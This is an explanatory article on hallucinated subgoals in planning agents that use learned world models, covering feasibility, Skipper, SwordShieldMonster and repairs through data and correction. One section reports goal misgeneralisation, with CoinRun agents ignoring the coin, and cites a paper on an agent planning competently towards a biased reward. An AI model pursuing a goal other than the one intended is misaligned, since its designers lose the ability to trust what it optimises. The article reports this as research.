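# Hallucinated subgoals in planning with learned world models

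## How an agent plans through imagined subgoals

A hallucinated subgoal is a situation that an AI agent's model generates as a step towards a goal, but that the agent cannot reach. The problem arises in agents that plan by using a model of their surroundings, learned from experience, to compare courses of action before taking one. Researchers build such agents to play games, navigate mazes and control robot arms. The learned model is never perfect, and hallucinated subgoals are one kind of error it makes.

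In a simple example, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with seven columns and five rows, and the exit is in the top right corner. A wall fills the fourth column except for its lowest cell, which is a door. The agent moves one cell at a time, so the shortest way out takes 14 moves: four down, six right, and four up. The agent's model, which has learned from pictures of the agent in many different cells, outputs a picture of the agent inside the wall, in the top row. That cell is three cells from both the agent and the exit, so a route through it appears to take only six moves. The agent chooses this route, walks two cells to the right, and pushes against the wall until its time runs out.

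### States, rewards and values

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment (here, the layout of the grid and the cell the agent is in). When the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and this change is called a *transition*. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment returns a number called the *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

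Agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) explains why with a navigation task. If the only reward comes on arrival and is not discounted, the agent has no incentive to hurry. If reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the 14-move route through the door is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The six-move route through the wall, if it existed, would be worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

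The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. It equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over any randomness. Most learning methods use this recursive structure, which lets an agent improve its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next.

### World models and latent states

There is no agreed definition of a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing power. For planning, a narrower definition is enough: a learned model that predicts what will happen next in the environment, usually given an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a *rollout*, a simulated future several steps long.

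Many current world models turn the camera image into a *latent state*, a vector of numbers, and predict the next vector instead of the next image. This lets the agent examine more possible futures with the same computing power, and the model need not use capacity on lighting and texture. But the compression can discard small details that matter. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object among the details at risk.

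*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a planner in which an encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into latent states. A predictor then estimates the latent states that each candidate sequence of actions would produce. The planner ranks the candidates by the squared distance between their final predicted state and the goal state, smallest first. The ranking depends only on this distance, so it does not account for whether the real environment would follow the predicted states.

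The candidates usually come from the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples many plans at random, scores them with the world model, keeps the best few (the "elites"), and samples again around those. Suppose a robot must push a block exactly 10 cm, and its model predicts that a push of strength *f* moves the block 2*f* cm. The first sample contains strengths of 1, 3, 4 and 8, with predicted distances of 2, 6, 8 and 16 cm. The best two are 3 and 4, so the next round samples around 3.5 and happens to draw 3, 4, 4.5 and 5.5. Now the best two are 4.5 and 5.5, and their average is 5, which gives a predicted distance of exactly 10 cm.

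A real plan is a sequence of such numbers, and the sample is much larger. *LeWorldModel* (2026) samples 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 elites each time, for a total of 9,000 simulated plans per decision. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) also samples 300 candidates on one of its tasks, but keeps 10 and stops after 15 rounds. In that task, the agent carries out only the first action of the best plan.

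### Planning now and planning in the background

All of this is *decision-time planning*: the agent uses the model to choose what to do in its current state. In *background planning*, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the agent interacts with the model during training to learn a better policy or better value estimates. The oldest example is Dyna, from 1991. It takes a state from past experience, uses a learned model to predict what would follow some action, and updates its value estimates as if the simulated transition had really happened. When the agent later has to act, it can simply use what it has learned.

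Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is always better. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared them in domains that require fast responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms, but in their modern forms decision-time planning matched or beat it, both when the agent planned while still learning and when it had to transfer to a new task. According to Zhao, the advantage of decision-time planning is that it can adapt immediately to the agent's current state, whereas background planning does its extra computation beforehand.

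### Why long tasks get subgoals

Planning one action at a time becomes hard as tasks get longer. With four possible moves, there are 4¹⁴ sequences of 14 moves, about 268 million. If the agent knew that it should pass through the door, it could plan seven moves to the door and then seven to the exit, which leaves only 2 × 4⁷, or 32,768, sequences to consider. Shorter plans also leave less room for prediction errors to build up from step to step. Subgoals can also help when the route includes a detour. The way to the door begins with four moves down, each of which increases the agent's straight-line distance from the exit, so a planner that scores plans by closeness to the exit is liable to choose moves that bring the agent closer right away.

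*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) measured how much subgoals help, using two world models that share one latent space, one predicting small steps and the other large ones. The planner uses the large-step model to find a route to the goal, then takes the first predicted state on that route as the subgoal for a second search with the small-step model. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, given only a picture of the result, this planner succeeded in 70% of trials, while the same small-step model without subgoals succeeded in none. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, subgoals raised the success rate from 84% to 89% when the goal lay 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% at 75 steps. The case for subgoals on long tasks looks strong from these numbers, though the remaining robot failures came mostly from imprecise perception and near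 misses, which may mean that coarse subgoals drop details the arm needs.

### One planning cycle

A planner that uses subgoals starts with a *generator*, the part of the agent that proposes targets. A *target* is a state, or a set of states, that the planner may try to reach. It becomes a *subgoal* once the agent pursues it on the way to something else. In the grid, the generator proposes two targets, the door and the cell inside the wall.

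Next comes a *distance estimator*, a network that predicts how many steps the agent's policy needs to get from one state to another. It labels every pair, and the result is a small map:

| From | To | Estimated moves | Real moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Exit | 14 | 14 |
| Start | Door | 7 | 7 |
| Door | Exit | 7 | 7 |
| Start | Wall cell | 3 | Never arrives |
| Wall cell | Exit | 3 | No agent can start there |

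The planner then searches the map for the best path. Skipper, one such agent described in Zhao's thesis, proposes 32 states, keeps 12 that are well spread out, and deletes every connection with an estimated length above eight steps. It then runs five rounds of *value iteration*, which repeatedly sets the value of each point on the map to that of the best move available from it. In the grid, the eight-step limit removes the direct connection from start to exit. Two routes remain, with estimated lengths of 14 and six steps, and the planner picks the shorter one.

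The planner passes the first subgoal on the chosen path to a *goal-conditioned policy*. Unlike an ordinary policy, which takes in only the current state, this one also takes in the subgoal, so a single network can serve for every subgoal. It issues actions until the agent reaches the subgoal or a time limit runs out (eight steps in Skipper), and then the planner chooses again. Some agents don't use such a policy. The robot arm above used a second CEM search instead and replanned at every step.

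Replanning can help the agent recover from surprises, but the search will return the same plan if the generator still proposes the wall cell and the estimator still places it one step away.

How much does the mistake cost? Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, give a formula for the worth of pursuing a target:

worth = reward on the way + γᵏ × value of the state where the pursuit ends

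Here *k* is the number of steps the pursuit lasts. A planner that assumes the agent will reach its target puts that target into the last term. For the wall cell, this gives 0.9³ × 0.9², or 0.59. But the pursuit actually ends after eight steps with the agent still beside the wall, 12 moves from the exit through the door. Even if the agent then takes the door, the true value is 0.9⁸ × 0.9¹¹, about 0.14, compared with 0.25 for heading to the door at once.

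### Learning from targets the agent did not choose

The goal-conditioned policy and the distance estimator both learn from experience, and early on the agent mostly fails. An agent that sets out for the exit and never gets there collects no reward. *Hindsight relabelling* makes such episodes useful by treating the cell where the agent ended up as its goal. Suppose the agent aims for the exit, moves two cells right and two cells down, and runs out of time. After relabelling, the episode is a successful four-move trip to the cell it reached. The policy can learn from it how to reach that cell, and the estimator learns that the cell is at most four moves from the start.

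*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which introduced the best-known version of relabelling, justifies it by noting that the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The recorded transitions therefore stay true whichever goal someone attaches to them afterwards. The learning method must be able to use behaviour that a different goal produced, which is known as *off-policy* learning. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still describes this as the most common form of relabelling, and says it requires a yes-or-no reward and a function that gives the goal any state achieves.

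The simplest version of relabelling uses the last state of the episode as the new target. Other common versions use any later state, or any state at all, from the same episode. Some agents also train their generator on relabelled pairs, so that it learns to propose states like those the agent went on to visit.

### Where a wrong target can enter

A wrong target comes from the generator, but it does damage only if the estimator gives it a finite distance, the search selects a path that contains it, and the policy takes it as a goal. The details depend on the planner. LEAP, an agent from 2019, uses CEM to assemble whole chains of subgoals, and Zhao and colleagues point out that one bad subgoal spoils the chain. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree of predicted states, has no separate subgoals, but any node in its tree may be a state that the game cannot produce. In Dyna, the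 wrong target is a predicted next state one step away. The agent does not try to reach that state, but the state's supposed value goes into the value estimates that later guide the agent.

According to Zhao and colleagues, these planners all assume that the agent can reach whatever the generator proposes, though their designers often leave this assumption unstated. Dyna and MuZero build it in by using every state that the model predicts. LEAP and Skipper estimate how far away a target is, so they could in principle reject one, but the estimates are often wrong for the targets they should reject.

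In the thesis, Zhao proves that Skipper's plans are nearly as good as its estimates allow. For convenience, Zhao explicitly assumes in the proof that every proposed state is reachable. To handle unreachable states, the estimator would have to output a discount of 0, the value for a journey that never ends. In the grid, it instead output 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the wall cell.

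## Which proposed targets cannot be reached

To say that an estimate for the wall cell is wrong, one needs a definition of "can be reached". Zhao and colleagues define it through the time of first arrival. Put the agent in state *s*, let it follow policy π, and count the steps until it first satisfies the target. Call that number *D*, and let *D* be infinite if the agent never gets there. The *τ-feasibility* of the target is the probability that *D* is at most τ:

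feasibility = P(*D* ≤ τ) = P(*D* = 1) + P(*D* = 2) + … + P(*D* = τ)

A target is τ-feasible if this probability is above zero, and τ-infeasible if it is zero.

Feasibility depends on the state, the policy and the target. In the seven-by-five grid, the door is seven moves from the start. For a policy that heads straight there, the door's feasibility is 0 when τ is 6 and 1 when τ is 7. For a policy that always moves right, it is 0 at any τ, because the agent gets stuck against the wall in the top row. But if the agent starts in the cell just left of the door, the same policy reaches the door in one move.

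A policy that picks its moves at random falls in between. From the start, 15 of the 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves end at the door, so the feasibility at τ = 7 is about 1 in 1,100. With unlimited time, the random policy is certain to find the door. The zero threshold is lenient enough to count a target as feasible even if the agent reaches it only once in 1,100 attempts, so a planner with a deadline needs the probability itself rather than a yes or no.

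### Three types of target

An agent's policy changes as it learns, and a target that is out of reach for a beginner may be easy later. To set such cases apart from targets that no agent could reach, Zhao and colleagues sort single-state targets by what would be possible with unlimited time and any policy:

- A *reachable* target (G.0) is a state that some policy can reach from the current one.
- A *permanently infeasible* target (G.1) is no state of the environment at all, so no policy reaches it from anywhere.
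- A *temporarily infeasible* target (G.2) is a real state that no policy can reach from the current one.

Only permanently and temporarily infeasible targets count as hallucinated. A reachable target can still be too far away for a particular planner. The exit in the small grid is 14 moves from the start, so it is infeasible within Skipper's limit of eight steps, but it is not hallucinated. Similarly, a model that predicts reaching a state in one action when it takes two is wrong about the action, but the state is still reachable and so not hallucinated.

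Zhao and colleagues built a grid called SwordShieldMonster in which all three types occur. The agent moves one cell at a time, in four directions, across a field scattered with lava. A sword and a shield lie in random cells, and a monster guards a treasure. The agent earns its only reward by reaching the monster with both items. If it arrives without them, or steps into lava, the episode ends with no reward. Every layout has a safe route to success.

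The agent picks up an item by walking onto its cell and can never drop it. A state includes where the agent stands and what it holds, so the states fall into four classes, in which the agent holds nothing, the sword, the shield, or both. Zhao lists the only four possible changes of class: from nothing to the sword, from nothing to the shield, and from either item alone to both. The agent can never return to a class it has left, and it cannot leave the class with both items.

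| The agent holds | Classes it can still be in | Classes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None |
| Sword only | Sword only, both | Nothing, shield only |
| Shield only | Shield only, both | Nothing, sword only |
| Both | Both | Nothing, sword only, shield only |

Suppose the agent has just picked up the sword. It can reach a state where it has both items and stands on a safe route to the monster. A picture of the grid with no agent in it is permanently infeasible, and so is a picture of the agent on a patch of floor with lava on all four sides, because it could not have got there alive. A picture of the agent one cell back, where it stood a moment ago with empty hands, is temporarily infeasible.

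### Why these targets are hard to recognise

The patch of floor surrounded by lava is harder to recognize as an error than the missing agent, because it looks like any other part of the grid. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced Skipper, describes how such a target can arise. Skipper's generator splits a state into a context, such as the map, and a partial description, such as the agent's position. It then creates new states by combining the current context with sampled descriptions. A sampled description can put the agent in a cell that is accessible on another map but not on the current one.

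In the training layouts, each cell is lava with a probability of 0.4. If we ignore the guarantee of a safe route, about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of floor cells away from the edge have lava on all four sides. In the hardest test layouts, the probability of lava is 0.55 and the share rises to about 9%. These figures don't include larger pockets, where several floor cells are cut off together.

Whether an enclosed cell is permanently or temporarily infeasible depends on where episodes can begin. If no episode starts inside the enclosed area, the agent is never there, so a picture of it there does not show a real state of the environment. If some episodes did start there, the picture would show a real state that an agent outside the area could not reach.

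A target can be a real state and still be hallucinated. The thesis defines hallucination as the generation of nonfactual beliefs, and a planner assumes that the agent can reach each target from its current state. If the target shows the agent a few cells away with empty hands, that assumption is sound for an agent whose hands are empty now but false for one that holds the sword. To catch the error, a check must therefore consider the current state as well as the target.

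According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers can easily overlook temporarily infeasible targets, partly because they exist only in some environments. But many practical tasks probably have such targets, since one action that cannot be undone is enough to create them. For example, a robot that has glued two parts together can no longer reach any state in which they are separate.

The table also shows that the risk of proposing an unreachable target grows as the agent makes progress. An agent holding neither item can still reach all four classes. Once it holds both, it can no longer reach three of them, which contain roughly three quarters of the real states in the grid. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent holding both items plans a route to the monster through a state in which it holds neither. Training episodes can start in any state that does not end the episode, so some begin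 with the agent already holding the sword. In those episodes, the states without the sword are unreachable from the first step.

Zhao and colleagues also use a simpler grid, RandDistShift, which has the lava but no items or monster. The agent only has to cross from one edge to a goal at the opposite edge. It can reach any non-terminal state from any other, so no target is temporarily infeasible before the episode ends. Experiments in RandDistShift therefore test agents only against permanently infeasible targets, while SwordShieldMonster has both kinds.

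### Targets that stand for several states

Many generators output a vector that stands for a set of states, such as all the cells around a door, and the agent succeeds when it reaches any one of them. The original Skipper worked this way. Its partial descriptions consisted of six binary values, and the agent counted as arriving when its own description matched the target's. Six binary values allow at most 64 combinations, so on a map with more than 64 open cells, some cells must share a description.

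Such a set can mix all three types. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing every infeasible member from a set doesn't change the set's feasibility, whatever the policy and the step limit. For example, if a target consists of the door and the wall cell, the agent can never enter the wall cell, so it reaches the set exactly when it reaches the door. The arrival time *D* is the same as if the door were the whole target, and so is the probability that *D* is at most τ. A set is therefore infeasible only if all its members are.

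This is useful because it may be unclear exactly which states a vector represents. It could represent any number of impossible states along with the real ones, and by the theorem the impossible states do not affect its feasibility.

However, the theorem assumes a fixed policy, and a goal-conditioned policy takes the target as an input, so adding an impossible member to the target set can change what the agent does. Given only the door, the agent might walk to it. Given the door and the wall cell, it might head for the wall cell because it is nearer, and push against the wall. The theorem still holds for this second behaviour, because the agent never reaches the door and the feasibility is zero with or without the wall cell in the set.

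A larger set of target states is also easier to satisfy by reaching a state that nobody wants. In two of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues counted the agent as having arrived when it was within one step of the target state, so each target covered up to five states. If a target covers an enclosed cell and the four lava cells around it, the set is feasible because the agent can walk into the lava, even though it cannot reach the enclosed cell. A planner still has to work out whether the agent should pursue a feasible target.

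### How often a generator proposes them

In most environments, researchers cannot count hallucinated targets because they have no complete list of what is reachable. The two grids are small enough for a program to enumerate every state and action and compute the true distances. Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 SwordShieldMonster layouts of 12 by 12 cells for 1.5 million steps, and repeated the training 20 times. About 3% of the generator's proposed targets were permanently infeasible, and about 5% were temporarily infeasible.

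Skipper considers many targets at once. Zhao and colleagues doubled the usual number of candidates to 64 for SwordShieldMonster because it has about four times as many states as RandDistShift. At a combined rate of 8%, about five of the 64 are hallucinated on average, two of them permanently infeasible and three temporarily infeasible. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate is hallucinated is 1 − 0.92⁶⁴, or about 99.5%.

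Skipper then discards most of the candidates and keeps 24. If this step removed good and bad targets at the same rate, about two hallucinated targets would remain on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 86% if errors were independent. They probably aren't, since all the candidates come from the same generator and map. Dependence would not change the average, but it would concentrate the bad targets in fewer planning rounds. Hallucinated targets should still be common in this grid, so the planner's success depends on how it handles them.

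LEAP assembles whole chains of subgoals, so its risk also grows with the length of the chain. If 8% of subgoals are hallucinated, a randomly assembled chain of three has a 22% chance of containing at least one. Zhao and colleagues found that faulty plans were much more frequent with longer chains. LEAP failed so often in the 12-by-12 version of SwordShieldMonster that they could not analyse the results, so they moved it to an 8-by-8 grid.

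These rates come from one kind of generator in one small, fully visible grid, so the rate in a robot's world model could be much higher or lower.

### How the training pairs change the rate

Skipper's generator learns from relabelled pairs of a current state and a target. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the target. The two common ones are *future*, which takes a later state from the same episode, and *episode*, which takes any state from that episode. The third, *pertask*, takes any state the agent has visited in the same layout, in any episode.

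With *future*, every pair is feasible because the agent went from one state to the other. With *episode*, the target comes before the current state in many pairs. Suppose an agent spends a third of an episode with nothing in hand, a third with the sword and a third with both items. If one draws the current state and the target at random from this episode, the target belongs to an earlier class in three of the nine equally likely combinations of classes. A third of the pairs would therefore teach the generator to propose states that the agent can no longer reach.

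*Pertask* can be worse, since it also mixes episodes that took different routes. The agent may pick up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. A pair can then combine a current state with only the sword and a target with only the shield, which no agent can reach from there. If the agent visited all four classes equally often, 7 of the 16 combinations of classes, or about 44%, would be infeasible.

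The measurements fit this explanation. A generator trained with *future* proposed significantly fewer temporarily infeasible targets than one trained with either alternative, and *pertask* introduced the most problematic pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore used *future* for the generator in their other experiments. They think *pertask* could still be useful when a generator has trouble learning to propose distant targets, although it leads to more hallucinations.

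None of the three methods reduced the rate to zero. The training pairs cannot directly cause permanently infeasible targets, because they contain only states the agent has visited. The generator produces these targets when it generalises beyond its examples. The same must be true of the temporarily infeasible targets that remain under *future*, since no training pair contains one.

A change to the pairs can be harmless in one environment but harmful in another. The Skipper paper suggests swapping the two states in each pair to stop the generator from proposing lava cells. A current state always has a successor, so after the swap the generator never learns to propose a state that ends the episode. This does little harm in RandDistShift, because the agent can always walk back. In SwordShieldMonster, swapping the pairs from *future* would train the generator on targets from the agent's past,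 many of them in classes the agent can no longer enter.

### Reachable goals that nobody intended

An agent can also pursue a target that is reachable but wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one it was trained on.

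The agent does reach the end of a CoinRun level, so a perfect test of feasibility would approve that target. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. This taught the agents what to aim for, but a hallucinated subgoal is an error about where the planner can go, so it needs a different remedy.

In his thesis, Zhao treats goal misgeneralisation as a form of delusional planning and argues that an agent that rejects more bad targets will also misgeneralise less. This is true if any bad target counts as a misgeneralised goal, but Langosco and colleagues use a narrower definition. They define rewards only over valid states, so a target inside a wall cannot count as a misgeneralised goal. Their CoinRun agents also had no target generator, and the researchers inferred the goal from behaviour, whereas Skipper's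 proposed targets can be inspected directly.

A better model of the environment does not necessarily help with both problems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of transitions and reward. A more accurate transition model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent may then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

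## Why world models predict impossible states, and repair through data

Skipper's generator learned only from states an agent had visited, yet about 3% of its targets were not states of the environment. The errors must come from how a model generalizes between and beyond its examples.

### Extending and blending examples

To be useful on a new map, a world model has to extend what it has learned beyond the recorded transitions, but ordinary training gives it only examples of what is possible. Suppose the generator's training data for the small grid shows the agent in every column of the top row except the fourth. A picture of the agent in the fourth column naturally extends the pattern, and it would be correct on a map without the wall.

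Blending is a more specific fault, in which a network predicts the average of several possible outcomes. Suppose a ball drops onto the top of a post and lands one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right the other half. If the network must give a single position *x* and its training penalises the squared error, its average penalty is ½(*x* − 1)² + ½(*x* + 1)², or *x*² + 1. The penalty is smallest at *x* = 0, which is the position of the post, where the ball never lands.

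Generative models are designed to sample one outcome instead of averaging them all, but diffusion models can still blend outcomes. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps. In 2024, Aithal and colleagues showed that diffusion models trained on separate clusters of examples also produce samples from the gaps between neighbouring clusters, an effect they called *mode interpolation* (a mode is one of the clusters). At the midpoint between two clusters, the correct direction for removing noise switches abruptly from pointing towards one cluster to pointing towards the other. A neural network computes a smooth function, so it can only approximate this switch, and some samples end up between the clusters.

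### Training data in which most attempts succeed

People who record data for robots usually show the task done properly. If a gripper closes near a fruit 100 times in the data and lifts it 95 times, a model that always predicts a lift is right 95% of the time. Learning to tell a good grasp from a near miss would improve the model's accuracy only slightly, but a planner needs that distinction.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of real robots and human hands. Each model received the first image and the exact sequence of actions, and had to predict the rest of the video. In one recording the gripper misses the fruit, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp. About 40% of the attempts in the benchmark's test data are failures, so a model that predicts success by default should score badly. In its training data, about 20% of the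 attempts are failed or clumsy.

A vision-language model scored each attempt by checking its last predicted frame against short statements about the real result, such as whether a certain fruit was on the table. For one robot, the AgiBot G2, the frames from the five world models tested matched between 33% and 60% of these statements on average, over episodes of about two minutes. The models predicted the arm much more accurately than the objects. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 out of 100 for agreement with the arm's real positions and 45 for the object's, and every other model also scored higher for the arm.

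These results fit the idea that models learn to expect success, but they could also reflect the difficulty of predicting contact. All five models adapted to the robot on the same mix of successes and failures, so the scores cannot separate the two explanations. The second is plausible because the action commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the fruit's movement depends on differences of a few millimetres at the fingertips.

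A fruit in the gripper is also a reachable state, so it would be a sound subgoal. The model mispredicts which actions lead there, and the planner may therefore pick the right subgoal but a bad way of reaching it.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

Small errors matter more in a long rollout, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step had an independent 1% chance of producing an impossible state, a 30-step rollout would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. Real errors are not independent, because once a model has predicted that the agent is inside a wall, it has to predict what happens next from a state unlike anything in its training data.

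*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in Wall, a simulated navigation task. The average error of the predicted latent states rose by 60%, from 1.77 at the first step to 2.83 at the ninth. In PointMaze, a maze task, each picture along the way still looked plausible, but by the 17th step the imagined agent had drifted into a part of the maze that the real agent never visited.

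A world model that is accurate at first may not stay accurate. Duan and colleagues combined outcomes, positions and appearance into one score out of 100. On the AgiBot robot, Cosmos 3 had the second-highest score over the first 30 seconds (54) but the lowest over the full episodes (27). The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, dropped only from 74 to 63.

### The data coverage hypothesis

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trace all these failures to sparse training data. They argue that a model hallucinates mainly where the data contain few examples of the relevant states and actions. If so, one could predict where a model will fail and repair it by changing the data instead of the architecture. They use "hallucination" more broadly than "hallucinated target", to mean any plausible-looking output that departs from what would really happen, including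 a reachable state predicted for the wrong action.

To test the idea, the researchers needed to control the training data and be able to collect more in a simulator. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects, navigation and arcade games. It records the action and reward at every step. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

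The model consists of an encoder, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder that turns latent states back into images. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
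- In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, something physically implausible happens during a rollout. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

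A perceptual error is especially troublesome for a planner because every later prediction starts from the wrong maze layout, so the agent could hit a wall even if the dynamics model is flawless.

### Signals that predict hallucination

Hansen and Wang derive three warning signals from the model itself, without labels or extra training. The first is the distance between a predicted latent state and the result of decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. This distance tends to be larger when the predicted scene is corrupted. The dynamics model produces a prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the second signal measures how much its estimate of the final result still changes in the later steps. The third measures how much predictions disagree when they are repeated with different random noise.

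All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each corrected signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that higher signals went with worse predictions. They measured quality as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last frame, and called a scene divergent if the model did no better than that forecast.

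They also measured how well each signal separates hallucinating cases from sound ones. Each number below is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinating case ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Actions ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability while removing noise | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.87 | 0.93 |
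| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signals clearly work, but the amount of motion alone predicts divergent scenes about as well. This is likely because divergence is defined by comparison with repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when almost nothing moves. The definition could also explain part of the 0.80 correlation. The signals' advantage is more convincing for ignored actions, where motion alone reaches only 0.80.

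The last two rows concern the coverage hypothesis. A task's frame count hardly predicts hallucination, but frame count is a poor measure of coverage because a long recording can show the same few situations repeatedly. Maps of four tasks support the hypothesis more directly, showing that the round-trip error is highest in places that rarely appear in the training data, especially around the edges.

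### Filling the gaps

The easiest repair is to sample the existing data differently. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the MMBench2 training data, and the 20 with the fewest supply only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang's *coverage-aware sampling* draws equally from every task, regardless of how many frames each has. The 20 smallest tasks then supply 10% of the training examples, about 14 times their previous share.

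After 30,000 further training steps for each part of the model, all three warning signals had fallen and rollouts had improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Some of this could come from training longer. A model that had the same extra training but used the new sampling only for its encoder and decoder improved by 0.42 decibels, so sampling the dynamics data evenly added about half a decibel.

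Resampling cannot add situations that the data lack. On the ten held-back tasks, the model's rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, with or without coverage-aware sampling. Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new trajectories for each of these tasks and each of ten familiar ones, then trained the model further. In one version, the agent imagined several courses of action and carried out the one with the highest round-trip error, to seek out the transitions that the model predicted worst.

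They compared this method with other ways of collecting the same amount of data. The task score comes from planning with CEM and ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random scores 0.118.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout gain over repeating the last frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
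| Actions with high predicted error | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

By seeking out bad predictions, the agent reached about 90% of the score it got from expert or human data, without needing an expert. The encoder and decoder also had to learn from the new data. When only the dynamics model trained on the random trajectories, rollouts stayed 11 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, presumably because the model was still planning in the wrong scene.

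However, better image predictions did not always improve planning. Random data improved the rollouts by 15 decibels but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the pattern makes sense, because a planner needs accurate predictions near the states that matter for its task, and random movement may seldom reach them.

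### Correcting a prediction without retraining

When new data or further training is impractical, another option is to leave the world model as it is and try to correct its predictions as it makes them, as Alrasheed and colleagues do. They distinguish two kinds of error. An *unreachable state* is one that no action could produce from the current state in one step. An *incorrect action outcome* is a state that another action could produce, but the chosen action could not. Suppose the agent in the small grid moves right. If the model predicts that it will be inside the wall three cells away, the state is unreachable. If the model predicts that it will be one cell down, the outcome is incorrect, because "down" would have led there.

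The first test corresponds to feasibility with a limit of one step. A state that is unreachable in one step may still be reachable in more, so it is not necessarily a hallucinated target.

The two kinds of error match two factors in Bayes' rule. For a current state *s*, an action *a* and a predicted next state *s′*,

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is proportional to P(*s′* | *s*) × P(*a* | *s*, *s′*)

The first factor is low if *s′* is unlikely to follow *s* under any action. The second is low if *s′* could follow *s* but *a* is unlikely to have caused the change. An *inverse-dynamics model*, which infers the action from two successive states, can estimate the second factor.

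For the first factor, Alrasheed and colleagues trained a small network on about 500 trajectories of real transitions. They added random noise to the real next state and taught the network to point back towards the original. Given a prediction from the world model, the network produces an arrow towards the nearest plausible next states. A long arrow suggests an error. The latent state has 196 parts, one for each image patch, so the arrow also indicates which patches are wrong. Moving the prediction slightly along the arrow corrects it.

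The network reached an AUROC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple statistical baseline. It located the faulty patches better in PointMaze (0.87 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50) than in Wall (0.71). These figures don't directly measure how well it detects impossible states, because Alrasheed and colleagues labelled the half of predictions with above-median errors as hallucinations, however small those errors were.

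The inverse-dynamics model did no better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model already takes the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually look like the result of that action. In the fruit example, a predicted lift fits the command to close the gripper and raise the arm, whether or not the fruit was between the fingers. The researchers dropped the second factor, so the finished method has no direct test for incorrect action outcomes.

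A single correction improved at least 98% of the predictions but reduced the error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. During a rollout its effect soon disappeared, so the method had to correct every step. Even then, the error reduction in Wall shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

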